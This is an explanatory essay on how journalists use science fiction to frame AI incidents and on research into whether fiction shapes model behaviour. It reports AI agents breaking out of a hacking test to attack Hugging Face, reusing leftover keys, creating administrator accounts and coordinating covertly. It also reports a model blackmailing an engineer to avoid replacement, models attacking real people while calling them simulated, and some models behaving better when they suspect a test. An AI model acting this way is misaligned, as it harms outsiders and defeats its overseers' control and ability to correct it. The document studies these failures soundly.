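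In a separate episode at OpenAI on 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says agents also moved further into its research network that day. Shutting down the earlier agents had not undone their work, and responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

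OpenAI briefly lost control of these agents in the ordinary sense, since it was neither directing nor constraining them. On Apollo Research's three-level scale, the incident looks like a "deviation", the mildest level, because the damage was limited and people contained it fairly easily once they knew about it.

### The comparison with Hogan

TITAN's bombardment of the lunar ridge, which opens Hogan's novel, has a good deal in common with the incident. Like OpenAI's agents, TITAN pursues its assigned goal by a method that nobody wanted. But TITAN lacks the common sense that Dyer hopes to teach computers to prevent such accidents, while OpenAI's agents had that kind of knowledge. Their instructions told them to use one particular flaw, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. They crossed that limit anyway, which is evidence against Dyer's cure.

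The isolated test world is also a close match, but at OpenAI the outer boundary failed and the off switch worked, the reverse of what happens on Hogan's space station. Hogan's characters rely on distance to protect the Earth, whereas OpenAI relied on software restrictions and gave the agents a service that could reach beyond them. The researchers on the station also watch Spartacus constantly, because they came to study its behaviour. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, and nobody there was following what the agents were doing with the software store.

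A third similarity is that in both cases the developers had helped to train the behaviour that later surprised them. Dyer's team provokes Spartacus on purpose, and it gets stronger because each test teaches it to overcome a new obstacle. Nobody deliberately provoked OpenAI's agents, but according to OpenAI, agents running the research model had trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access existed, and training rewarded some improvised workarounds. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, agents soon found new routes.

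The war and the peace in Hogan's novel have no real counterpart in the incident. The war depends on a machine with a built-in drive to survive, whereas agents in the incident volunteered for "permadeath". The peace comes when the machine, Spartacus, realises that the creatures fighting it have minds, but OpenAI's agents knew about people from the start. They did discover one another, which made the attack possible. Among the 100 recruits in METR's sample, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining. Seeing other agents as worth helping did not protect Hugging Face, and the attack ended without the agents having a change of heart.

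### Misbehaving or rogue?

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Deutsche Welle published a report headlined "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" (Fatimah, 2026). People have argued about the word "rogue" ever since. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* summarises a useful distinction that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond drew between an AI that misbehaves by doing something its developers did not want and a rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. On this view, the July agents were misbehaving but not rogue.

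The answer to the first part of Hammond's test is fairly clear. The agents ran commands on other people's computers, but in the published accounts the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's, where staff could shut them down. A model that had copied itself to machines its developers could not reach would be a much more serious problem. The second part is harder to apply. The agents repeatedly got around restrictions and security checks, which is evading control of a sort, but they seem to have done so because these were in the way of the test, rather than to be free of supervision. Hammond's category still fits, though the two kinds of behaviour could look much the same to a security team during an attack.

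Several critics reject the idea that anything rebelled. The security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." Mogull (2026), in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, compares the incident to a science fiction film but adds that the AI was pursuing its objective and had not turned on people. The computer scientist Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, argues that systems in this test are designed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers. Newport blames OpenAI's sloppiness, not a "rogue" agent.

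Newport is right about the sloppiness, and the August reports strengthened that case by documenting the missed warnings. But they also weakened the claim that the agents were simply doing their job. As KQED put it, the models were told to hack but "not told to leave the building". Careless security explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them did so after noting in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Even Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* accepts that the models acted with considerable autonomy and that OpenAI's security failed.

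Astral Codex Ten argues the opposite, that this was a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) going rogue. The blog concedes that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but replies, "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" It cites a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with no ill will toward anyone is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and follows that instruction by converting the whole world into paperclips.

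Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, since Woodward and Mogull deny malice and Astral Codex Ten doesn't claim any. The commentators disagree more about how much can be learned from the incident about more capable systems. Newport treats it mainly as a lesson in running tests properly. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of ability and independence. In a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators suggests that it might be the last such warning.

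In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running the agents with the instructions and software its customers use could reduce their tendency to attack computers outside the test by a factor of more than 100. The July conditions were unusual, with safeguards off, impossible tasks and very large budgets. But laboratories need to test their most capable models without safeguards to learn what they can do, so some version of those conditions will recur.

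Astral Codex Ten also asked whether such an AI would resist being turned off if shutdown would keep it from getting a good score. The July records don't show whether one would, because nobody told an agent with a good chance of passing that a person was about to switch it off. Some agents ended their own runs to help other agents cheat, and others stopped without any apparent warning.

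## How do journalists and commentators use fiction to explain incidents?

Writers mention Skynet or HAL in news stories for different reasons. Some use the name as shorthand for a machine out of control. Others use it as proof that an old warning has come true, as a joke, or as a foil, an exaggerated version of events that the writer then corrects. In four much-discussed episodes between 2017 and 2026, these references conveyed that people were worried about control, but they tended to replace the actual cause of the machine's behavior with one from a film.

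### Facebook's negotiating bots

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) describes chatbots trained at Facebook to haggle over books, hats and balls. The bots learned from 5,808 conversations between people, then practised bargaining with each other for points. The paper mentions only in passing that when both bots in a practice session kept learning, their language drifted away from English, because they earned points for good deals and none for being intelligible. The researchers therefore let only one of the pair learn, and regularly retrained it on the human conversations.

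Several news organisations reported between 30 July and 1 August that Facebook had shut down its AI because the bots were speaking a language of their own, according to a timeline by the Indian fact-checker BOOM. International Business Times asked, "Did we humans just create Frankenstein?" The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected headlines including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that an Australian television channel had declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

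Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked and that the project was still running. The researchers had stopped some experiments and changed the scoring because they wanted bots that could talk to people. The headlines were based on a real decision, but reporters who knew the escape plot, in which frightened people try to shut the machine down, attributed a fear to the researchers that they hadn't felt. Snopes suspects that the timing helped. Elon Musk had warned American governors on 15 July that AI threatened human civilisation. In the public quarrel that followed, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called such talk "pretty irresponsible", so readers were ready for news of a dangerous AI at Facebook itself.

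The people who corrected the story used the same films. Gizmodo complained of "Skynet-esque headlines" and explained that nobody at Facebook thought they had "untethered a potential Skynet". TechRadar's *Facebook chatbots creating their own language is not ‘hasta la vista’* (2017) made fun of the panic by recalling how everyone laughed at *Terminator 2* in 1991. But the joke repeated one of the story's errors, that the bots' programmers couldn't understand them. The shorthand was easy to decipher. For example, a bot might repeat a word several times to show how many items it wanted.

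Contrasting the bots with Skynet made it clear that they had no hostile plans, but it also set a very low standard, since almost any experiment looks harmless next to a nuclear war. Lewis and his colleagues had reported that their bots "learnt to deceive", which is more relevant to control than garbled English. A bot would feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, then give the item up as if making a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and neither Gizmodo nor Snopes mentions it.

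In February 2026 much the same thing happened with Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents could post, when reports spread that bots were plotting to talk in private. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interviewed Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, who felt he was watching the "same movie play out over and over again". Someone who investigated the three most popular screenshots traced two of them to people marketing messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist. Meanwhile a security firm had discovered the real danger to users, an unprotected Moltbook database containing 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses, but this made a weaker headline than bots conspiring.

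Reports of secret communication between bots are not always false alarms, although the 2017 and Moltbook cases could easily have given that impression. Kahn warned that agents trained by trial and error to cooperate might well develop private ways of communicating. Within three months of Kahn's article, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages where nobody had meant them to.

### A drone attack that never happened

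In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for the killing, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published the story in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" and said it seemed "plucked from a science fiction thriller".

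Commentators soon used the comparison as an argument. PC Gamer reported that a Skynet-style end of the world "might be more plausible than some people thought". Tuquero (2023) noted in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* that a video on Instagram went further and claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own".

No such test had taken place, even in simulation. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's explanation that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The Society added a notice to its website on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Jalopnik, which had repeated the claim, followed up with *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

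People cited Skynet to say that a warning had come true, but their evidence was another made-up story. A real drone in a simulation might have done something duller, such as circling until its fuel ran out. Hamilton invented his drone's behavior to suit his point, including its attack on the tower. Another officer at the same conference was also writing fictional accounts of future air operations, for decision-makers, but labelled them as fiction.

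The thought experiment is still useful because it shows how a careless scoring rule could turn a person's veto into an obstacle. The comparison with Skynet obscured this, because Skynet attacks people it regards as a threat, while the drone in the story is trying to collect points. The denials then made it easy to dismiss the idea along with the event, although Hamilton maintained that the scenario was "a plausible outcome" and that nobody needed to run the test to see why.

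### Blackmail at an invented company

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a report on the model's safety tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The testers had left it only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had more choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

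This time the model really did write the threats, and the distortion was mostly in the headlines. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explains further down that the company was fictional and the choices limited. Fortune (2025) likewise called the test "fictional and highly contrived" in the body of its report. Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, turned the result into a prediction about the reader. The 84% blackmail rate that Shibu gives applies to one situation that the testers built to bring the behaviour out, so it is compatible with Anthropic's statement, quoted by the BBC, that such responses were "rare and difficult to elicit". Customers can infer very little from that rate about how often the situation will arise.

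In June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, and the models differed a good deal. In one test, five of them had blackmail rates between 79% and 96%, while GPT-4o blackmailed 15% of the time and Claude Haiku 3.5 10% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers changed the prompt. Fortune (2025) listed the five high rates and reported that all the leading models behaved similarly.

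In the study, Anthropic found that a threat of replacement could be enough to provoke harmful behaviour, but so could a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, even when the emails made clear that nobody would replace the model. Headlines described the behaviour as "self-preservation", which is what most people remember about HAL, but that term does not explain the second case. Developers who expected models to cause harm only to avoid being shut down might think that promising never to delete a model would solve the problem, but that promise would not address harm a model causes to finish its job.

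The test was built like a thriller, giving the model a secret, a deadline and an enemy within a few pages of email. Anthropic admitted that its prompts put a lot of important information close together. Willison enjoyed the company's comparison of this to Chekhov's gun, the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later.

Some commentators nonetheless took the results as a sign that rogue AI was no longer science fiction. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, wrote that worries about rogue AI had until then "been confined mostly to the realm of science fiction". Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, recalled more than a decade of warnings to which "the standard response was: science fiction", and argued that people were now creating a "Terminator-style scenario". Krueger, a machine learning researcher who campaigns for a halt to advanced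 AI development, has a fair complaint, since calling an argument science fiction doesn't refute it. But Krueger's summary of the evidence, that Anthropic found AI systems "willing to kill to survive in testing", omits an important caveat from the researchers themselves, who called the lethal version of the test "extremely contrived".

Krueger also contrasts fiction with real AI. Krueger tells readers who hope for unbreakable safeguards, like Asimov's laws of robotics, that the idea is "itself a sci-fi concept", because developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line. This contrast is more informative than the reference to *The Terminator* because it corrects a specific mistake about how the technology works.

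### "Skynet Day"

Five days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Associated Press published *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026). The article opens with the line "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us", a reference to the writer and director of *The Terminator*. Kellman and Bahr write that four decades after the film, its AI, Skynet, "looks more like a forecast" of the incident than pure speculation.

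Kellman and Bahr describe "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, although they don't name anybody who used it. The date marks the public's alarm, since nothing notable happened to the agents that day. Hugging Face had locked them out nine days earlier, and OpenAI had admitted its role on the 21st. *Terminator 2* does have a decisive day, as the article recounts, because Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Later investigations of the OpenAI incident found weeks of smaller violations going back to April, so the name fits the facts even less well now, though Kellman and Bahr couldn't have known this in July.

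Halfway through, they change their position. They explain that Skynet is "not at hand" and that Cameron probably wasn't giving a warning or a forecast, since legend has it that the film began with a fever dream. This correction is sensible, but readers who stop after the first few paragraphs miss it and are left with the impression that the film came true.

The more serious problem is that Kellman and Bahr explain that Skynet attacked to preserve itself but never explain why OpenAI's agents attacked, although OpenAI had already said publicly that its models were after the answers to a test. The article also doesn't mention that the test measured hacking ability or that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards. An article about a film's influence doesn't have to retell the news, and this one links to the agency's earlier report. But anyone who reads just the feature will learn only Skynet's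 motive.

Kellman and Bahr also make a more apt comparison, to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door. An animal can try a door handle without a grudge or a theory of its own existence, which is much closer to what the agents were doing. Their "Frankensteinian" question, "What if it breaks out?", fits Frankenstein's creature less well, because nobody confined it.

The article then turns to war, describing Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people from 0 to 100 according to how likely they are to be militants, and Gospel, which suggests targets for strikes. Israel's military says its analysts examine the targets independently. The article also cites General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, who spoke in 2016 of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning machines that could make life-or-death decisions before people had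 agreed on the rules. These matters are important, but they differ from what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did something their developer didn't want, whereas targeting software does what the army using it wants. Better sandboxes would help only with the first problem. The article seems to group the two mainly because Skynet is both an escaped AI and a weapon.

Other writers described the same event without referring to the film. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, introduced it to readers of TIME as "a loss-of-control scenario" and noted that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. This description is just as alarming as "Skynet Day", and it gives readers a better idea of what to worry about.

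The satirist cliveoseman (2026), in *Open AI plays down 'rogue' incident*, welcomed "our new robot overlords" and asked only that humanity's liquidation be quick. He or she mocks the panic with this joke and, in the headline, mocks a company trying to make light of a break-in. Ridicule of this kind doesn't require the writer to take a position, and it can amuse both readers who think the danger is absurd and readers who think OpenAI is hopeless.

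### HAL as a reassurance and as a warning

*The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (Greenbaum, 2026) appeared on the technology site BGR on 5 July 2026, three days before the agents began the run that led to the attack. Its one-line description for search engines and shared links recalls the fear that AI would think for itself and turn against humanity like HAL, and adds that "nothing of the sort can happen yet". The July attack doesn't show that this was wrong, because the line denies only that a thinking machine could turn on humanity, not that software could get out of a test environment and steal from another company.

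Greenbaum's tone is more worried in the article than in its description. Greenbaum writes that some AIs "have begun to act like HAL 9000", although they "have yet to actually kill people", and cites the blackmail research as evidence, calling the behavior "a very HAL 9000 approach to survival". But HAL kills most of the crew and tries to lock the last astronaut out of the ship; he never blackmails anyone. Greenbaum also points out that people now let AI screen job applicants and ask it for therapy and legal advice. This part of the comparison works better, since HAL too was dangerous mainly because the crew had left so much to him.

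Critics of AI hype had made a similar contrast earlier in the year. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) summarised the linguist Emily Bender's argument that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. The National Geographic article it drew on credits HAL with giving people the idea that they might lose control of their machines, although *Frankenstein* arguably did so about 150 years earlier. Bender may well be right about thinking and feeling, but a system needs neither to break into a computer, so showing that real AI falls short of a conscious machine doesn't settle whether people could lose control of it.

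In *Forget Skynet*, an essay for the entertainment site Den of Geek, Rojas (2026) finds a more instructive warning in HAL's conflicting instructions than in Skynet's hostility. Rojas cites an early screenplay in which mission control diagnoses an "incompatible conflict" between telling the truth and obeying orders to lie. Rojas also imagines asking an AI to get you to the airport as quickly as possible, which raises the same problem of unstated limits as the lunar accident in Hogan's novel. The essay then applies these ideas to the July incident, and notes OpenAI's finding that some agents gave up on tasks they couldn't solve while others tried increasingly risky methods.

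HAL is a better guide to the incident than Skynet because he kills for the sake of a mission, not out of hatred. The comparison is still imperfect. Unlike HAL, OpenAI's agents had not been given contradictory orders. The airport example doesn't quite describe them either. Many of the July agents understood the limit and crossed it anyway, whereas the essay's subtitle says the real danger is an AI that "doesn't understand us". HAL is also a single machine, so he doesn't help readers picture hundreds of agents that recruit one another.

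### "Civilisations" and "denialism"

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI in a widely shared post, each rising from the ashes of the one before. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, compared the post to a dish that mixes good food with excrement so thoroughly that nobody can tell them apart. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus quotes, agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to the language.

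Patel's version, unlike "Skynet Day", reflected that the trouble went on for months, that OpenAI interrupted it more than once, and that later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. But "civilisation" also suggests loyalty and a shared wish to survive. The agents that regained access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July used keys they found in a software store, which they could do without inheriting a culture from whoever left the keys there.

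In an opinion piece for her university in Brussels, VUB, the mathematician Ann Dooms argues that talk of civilisations protects OpenAI, because it turns "serious technical blunders" into a tale of astonishing machines and "even earns OpenAI admiration". In her account, the scoring rewarded undesirable actions, nobody detected them, and the supposedly closed environment had holes in it. She blames "cowboy practices" in the race to develop AI and expects worse accidents.

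Dooms is right that a company has reasons to prefer "our model is frighteningly clever" to "we left the door open". Her account is also the more practical one, since an engineer could fix every item in it. But it leaves out that the agents divided up the work and left instructions for one another, which sounded the most like science fiction but was true. Faulty scoring can explain why the agents gained by cheating, but a security team also needs to know that they will coordinate in this way. Words like "recruited" and "volunteered" are useful for describing this behaviour as long as readers don't take them as evidence of feelings.

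Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* criticized people who dismissed the incident entirely. Its author, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, had described a Reuters report of agents leaving notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions as "the stuff of sci-fi", and got hostile replies on Bluesky. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. Others objected that software has no intentions, or that the model was just repeating hacker stories and science fiction from its training data. Platformer replies that a company whose servers are under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea.

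The marketing theory deserves the harsh treatment. Booth reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, which would be strange if it were taking part in an advertising campaign. The label "denialism" is less fair to people like Dooms, who accept the facts but dispute the vocabulary. Platformer concedes that attributing values and intentions to models can let the people who built them avoid responsibility. Angry replies to one post are also a poor sample of what sceptics think.

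By October, some attempts to correct the commentary contained errors of their own. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that commentators had panicked because they believed the AI industry's own story about the power of its agents. Higgins's advice to wait for more facts was good, since investigators later revised their account of both the agents' motive and the date the trouble began. But Higgins also claimed that later research showed the agents following a logical path to an outside server "rather than 'cheating' or 'hacking'". The same research found that the agents used stolen credentials and aimed to fool a scorer, which is hacking and cheating even though the path was logical.

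### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

These episodes all attracted attention because they were sensational in some way, so they are a poor guide to ordinary reporting. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three people then judged each paragraph's outlook and marked any specific hopes and concerns.

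Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. The total number of AI articles also rose sharply after 2009, so readers would have come across the fear far more often than the change in share suggests. A smaller analysis of Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend.

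The trend is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and one vote out of three was enough to count a mention. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. They don't report the same check for loss of control.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether fiction contributed to the rise. The newspaper's "science fiction" label was most strongly associated with AI in the early 1990s, well before the fear became common, and one of the articles behind the later increase reported a debate among computer scientists. But discussion of AI in fiction also grew over the thirty years. Fast and Horvitz's definition of loss of control also included two fictional examples, Skynet and *Ex Machina*, so somebody applying it might count a film review as an expression of fear and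 overlook an article about officials who no longer question their software's output.

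## If an AI is imitating science fiction, is the danger less real?

The danger is just as real if an AI is imitating science fiction. The source of a model's bad habit matters for fixing it, but makes no difference to the people it harms. The sceptics who dismissed the attack on Hugging Face as a model repeating science fiction treated three separate claims as one: that fiction in the training data makes such behaviour more likely, that the model mistakes its situation for a story or an exercise, and that the behaviour is therefore harmless. There is some evidence for the first two claims, but the third doesn't follow from either.

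### How a model could pick up a character

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. To continue a story well, the model has to predict what its characters would do, whether the character is a detective or a ship's computer that has just learned that the crew plan to disconnect it. After pretraining, the model can play almost any character, and developers then train it to play one in particular, a helpful AI assistant. By then it has been trained on a great deal of writing about how AIs behave, including many stories in which they lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off.

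Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think imitation of science fiction helps explain why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 test. They considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chat where it never had to use tools or act on its own. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what AI characters usually do, which they suspect it learned mostly from science fiction.

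One of their results fits this explanation well. In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic had trained the model to make Claude behave well, and it apparently predicted worse behavior from other AIs. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so playing a different character can't be the whole explanation.

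### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave. They generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and trained a model on them before training it on ordinary chat examples. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other kinds of misbehavior tested.

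In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Compared with training on documents alone, adding about 12,000 stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of the stories were simply about a difficult conversation in which the AI stays calm.

This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fiction caused the bad behaviour, since a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. Other kinds of text also worked. Training on a small set of chats in which the assistant advises a person with an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour on the same tests to about zero. Kutasov and colleagues think it helps to show a model the reasons for a decision, which a narrator can do by describing a character's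 thoughts. They don't know which features of the stories matter, and say that any set of stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

The researchers caution that they tested a limited range of temptations and ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, which is what OpenAI says happened to its agents before the July attack.

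### What happens when a model reads about bad AIs

A more direct test is to vary the material about AI in a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% computer-generated material, which described AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

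The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action typically helped an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. The added material described situations like those in about 2,700 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back another 1,500 to test whether any effect carried over to them. The table gives the share of bad choices.

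| What the model read | Questions matched to the added texts | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus texts on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus texts on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence here that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. It can't show how much of that effect comes from fiction, because the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text and removed research and news as well as fiction about AIs like HAL 9000. The added material also mixed imitation research papers and news reports with science fiction and film summaries.

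Training a model on extra texts about misbehaving AI had a surprisingly small effect. The model was trained on an average of nearly 2,800 documents for each matched question, all describing an AI that made the bad choice, yet its rate of bad choices on those questions rose by only six percentage points. The rate didn't rise at all on the held-out questions. Perhaps the ordinary training text already contained so many bad examples that adding more made little difference.

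Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same standard further training in conversation and safety. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra texts about misbehaving AI then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. But bad examples added only towards the end of pretraining did lead to a lasting increase in bad choices. The benefit of good examples also lasted. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on texts about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

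It is uncertain how much of this applies to the systems people use. The models were far less capable than current ones, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. A choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what an agent would do after ten hours of failing at a task. Even in these small models, good examples didn't prevent broad misbehavior after later training on a narrow set of unsafe examples.

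### Real systems taken for an exercise

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July 2026 the company said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

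In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. But it had also reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "not okay", according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

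Anthropic reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding work, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no unfinished task that depended on the answer.

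An internal research model checked at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped at once, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that its target was a real company, but attacked it on the assumption that it was permitted because it shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Confusion between fiction and reality explains very little of its behaviour.

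### Telling the model that its target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem in July 2026 while testing how well Mythos 5 could hack. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

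Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers were unsure how much the agent had believed it was in a "fictional test scenario". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation that could not reach real people, to find out whether that belief mattered.

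Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The additions made no difference to the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs.

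The researchers also asked the model about its situation directly, and here the additions did change its answers. With about four of them, it said more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So it could reach the right conclusion when asked, but it attacked when given the same information and left to work.

Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three runs out of 25. An explicit ban apparently influenced Mythos 5 far more than knowing that it would hurt someone. But the researchers tested the ban only in combination with the 16 other additions, so its effect alone is unknown.

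Many of the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers keep in their projects. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were invented, although it had been in use only since June 2026. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't be an innocent stranger, because no proper exercise would make it attack one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" because simple confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

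They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task. Anthropic found examples of such reasoning in its training runs, but the reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against training having rewarded it directly. The institute didn't have detailed information about the training, and Anthropic was assessing its own work, so the cause is still uncertain. Neither investigation traced the behaviour to science fiction.

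The replay is limited because the model really was in a simulation, so any doubts it had about the added information were justified. To see whether the behaviour was more general, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. In its reasoning, it described the online services as real more often than as simulated, so disbelief is unlikely to explain most of the attacks. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. It attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

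Newer Claude models did much better on these exercises. Claude Opus 5 attempted delivery in 1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, which may be why they behaved well. Recognising a test can make a model's results misleadingly good as well as misleadingly bad.

### Does a mistaken belief make the action harmless?

An actor who fires a loaded gun, believing it is a prop, may not be a murderer, but that belief doesn't protect the person in front of the gun. Likewise, even if Mythos 5 was imitating fiction, that didn't protect the 15 systems that installed its software. Willison found the attacks in the institute's tests "entirely unsurprising" because the testers had allowed internet access and turned off safeguards. That is a fair comment on the tests, but a predictable attack can still do damage.

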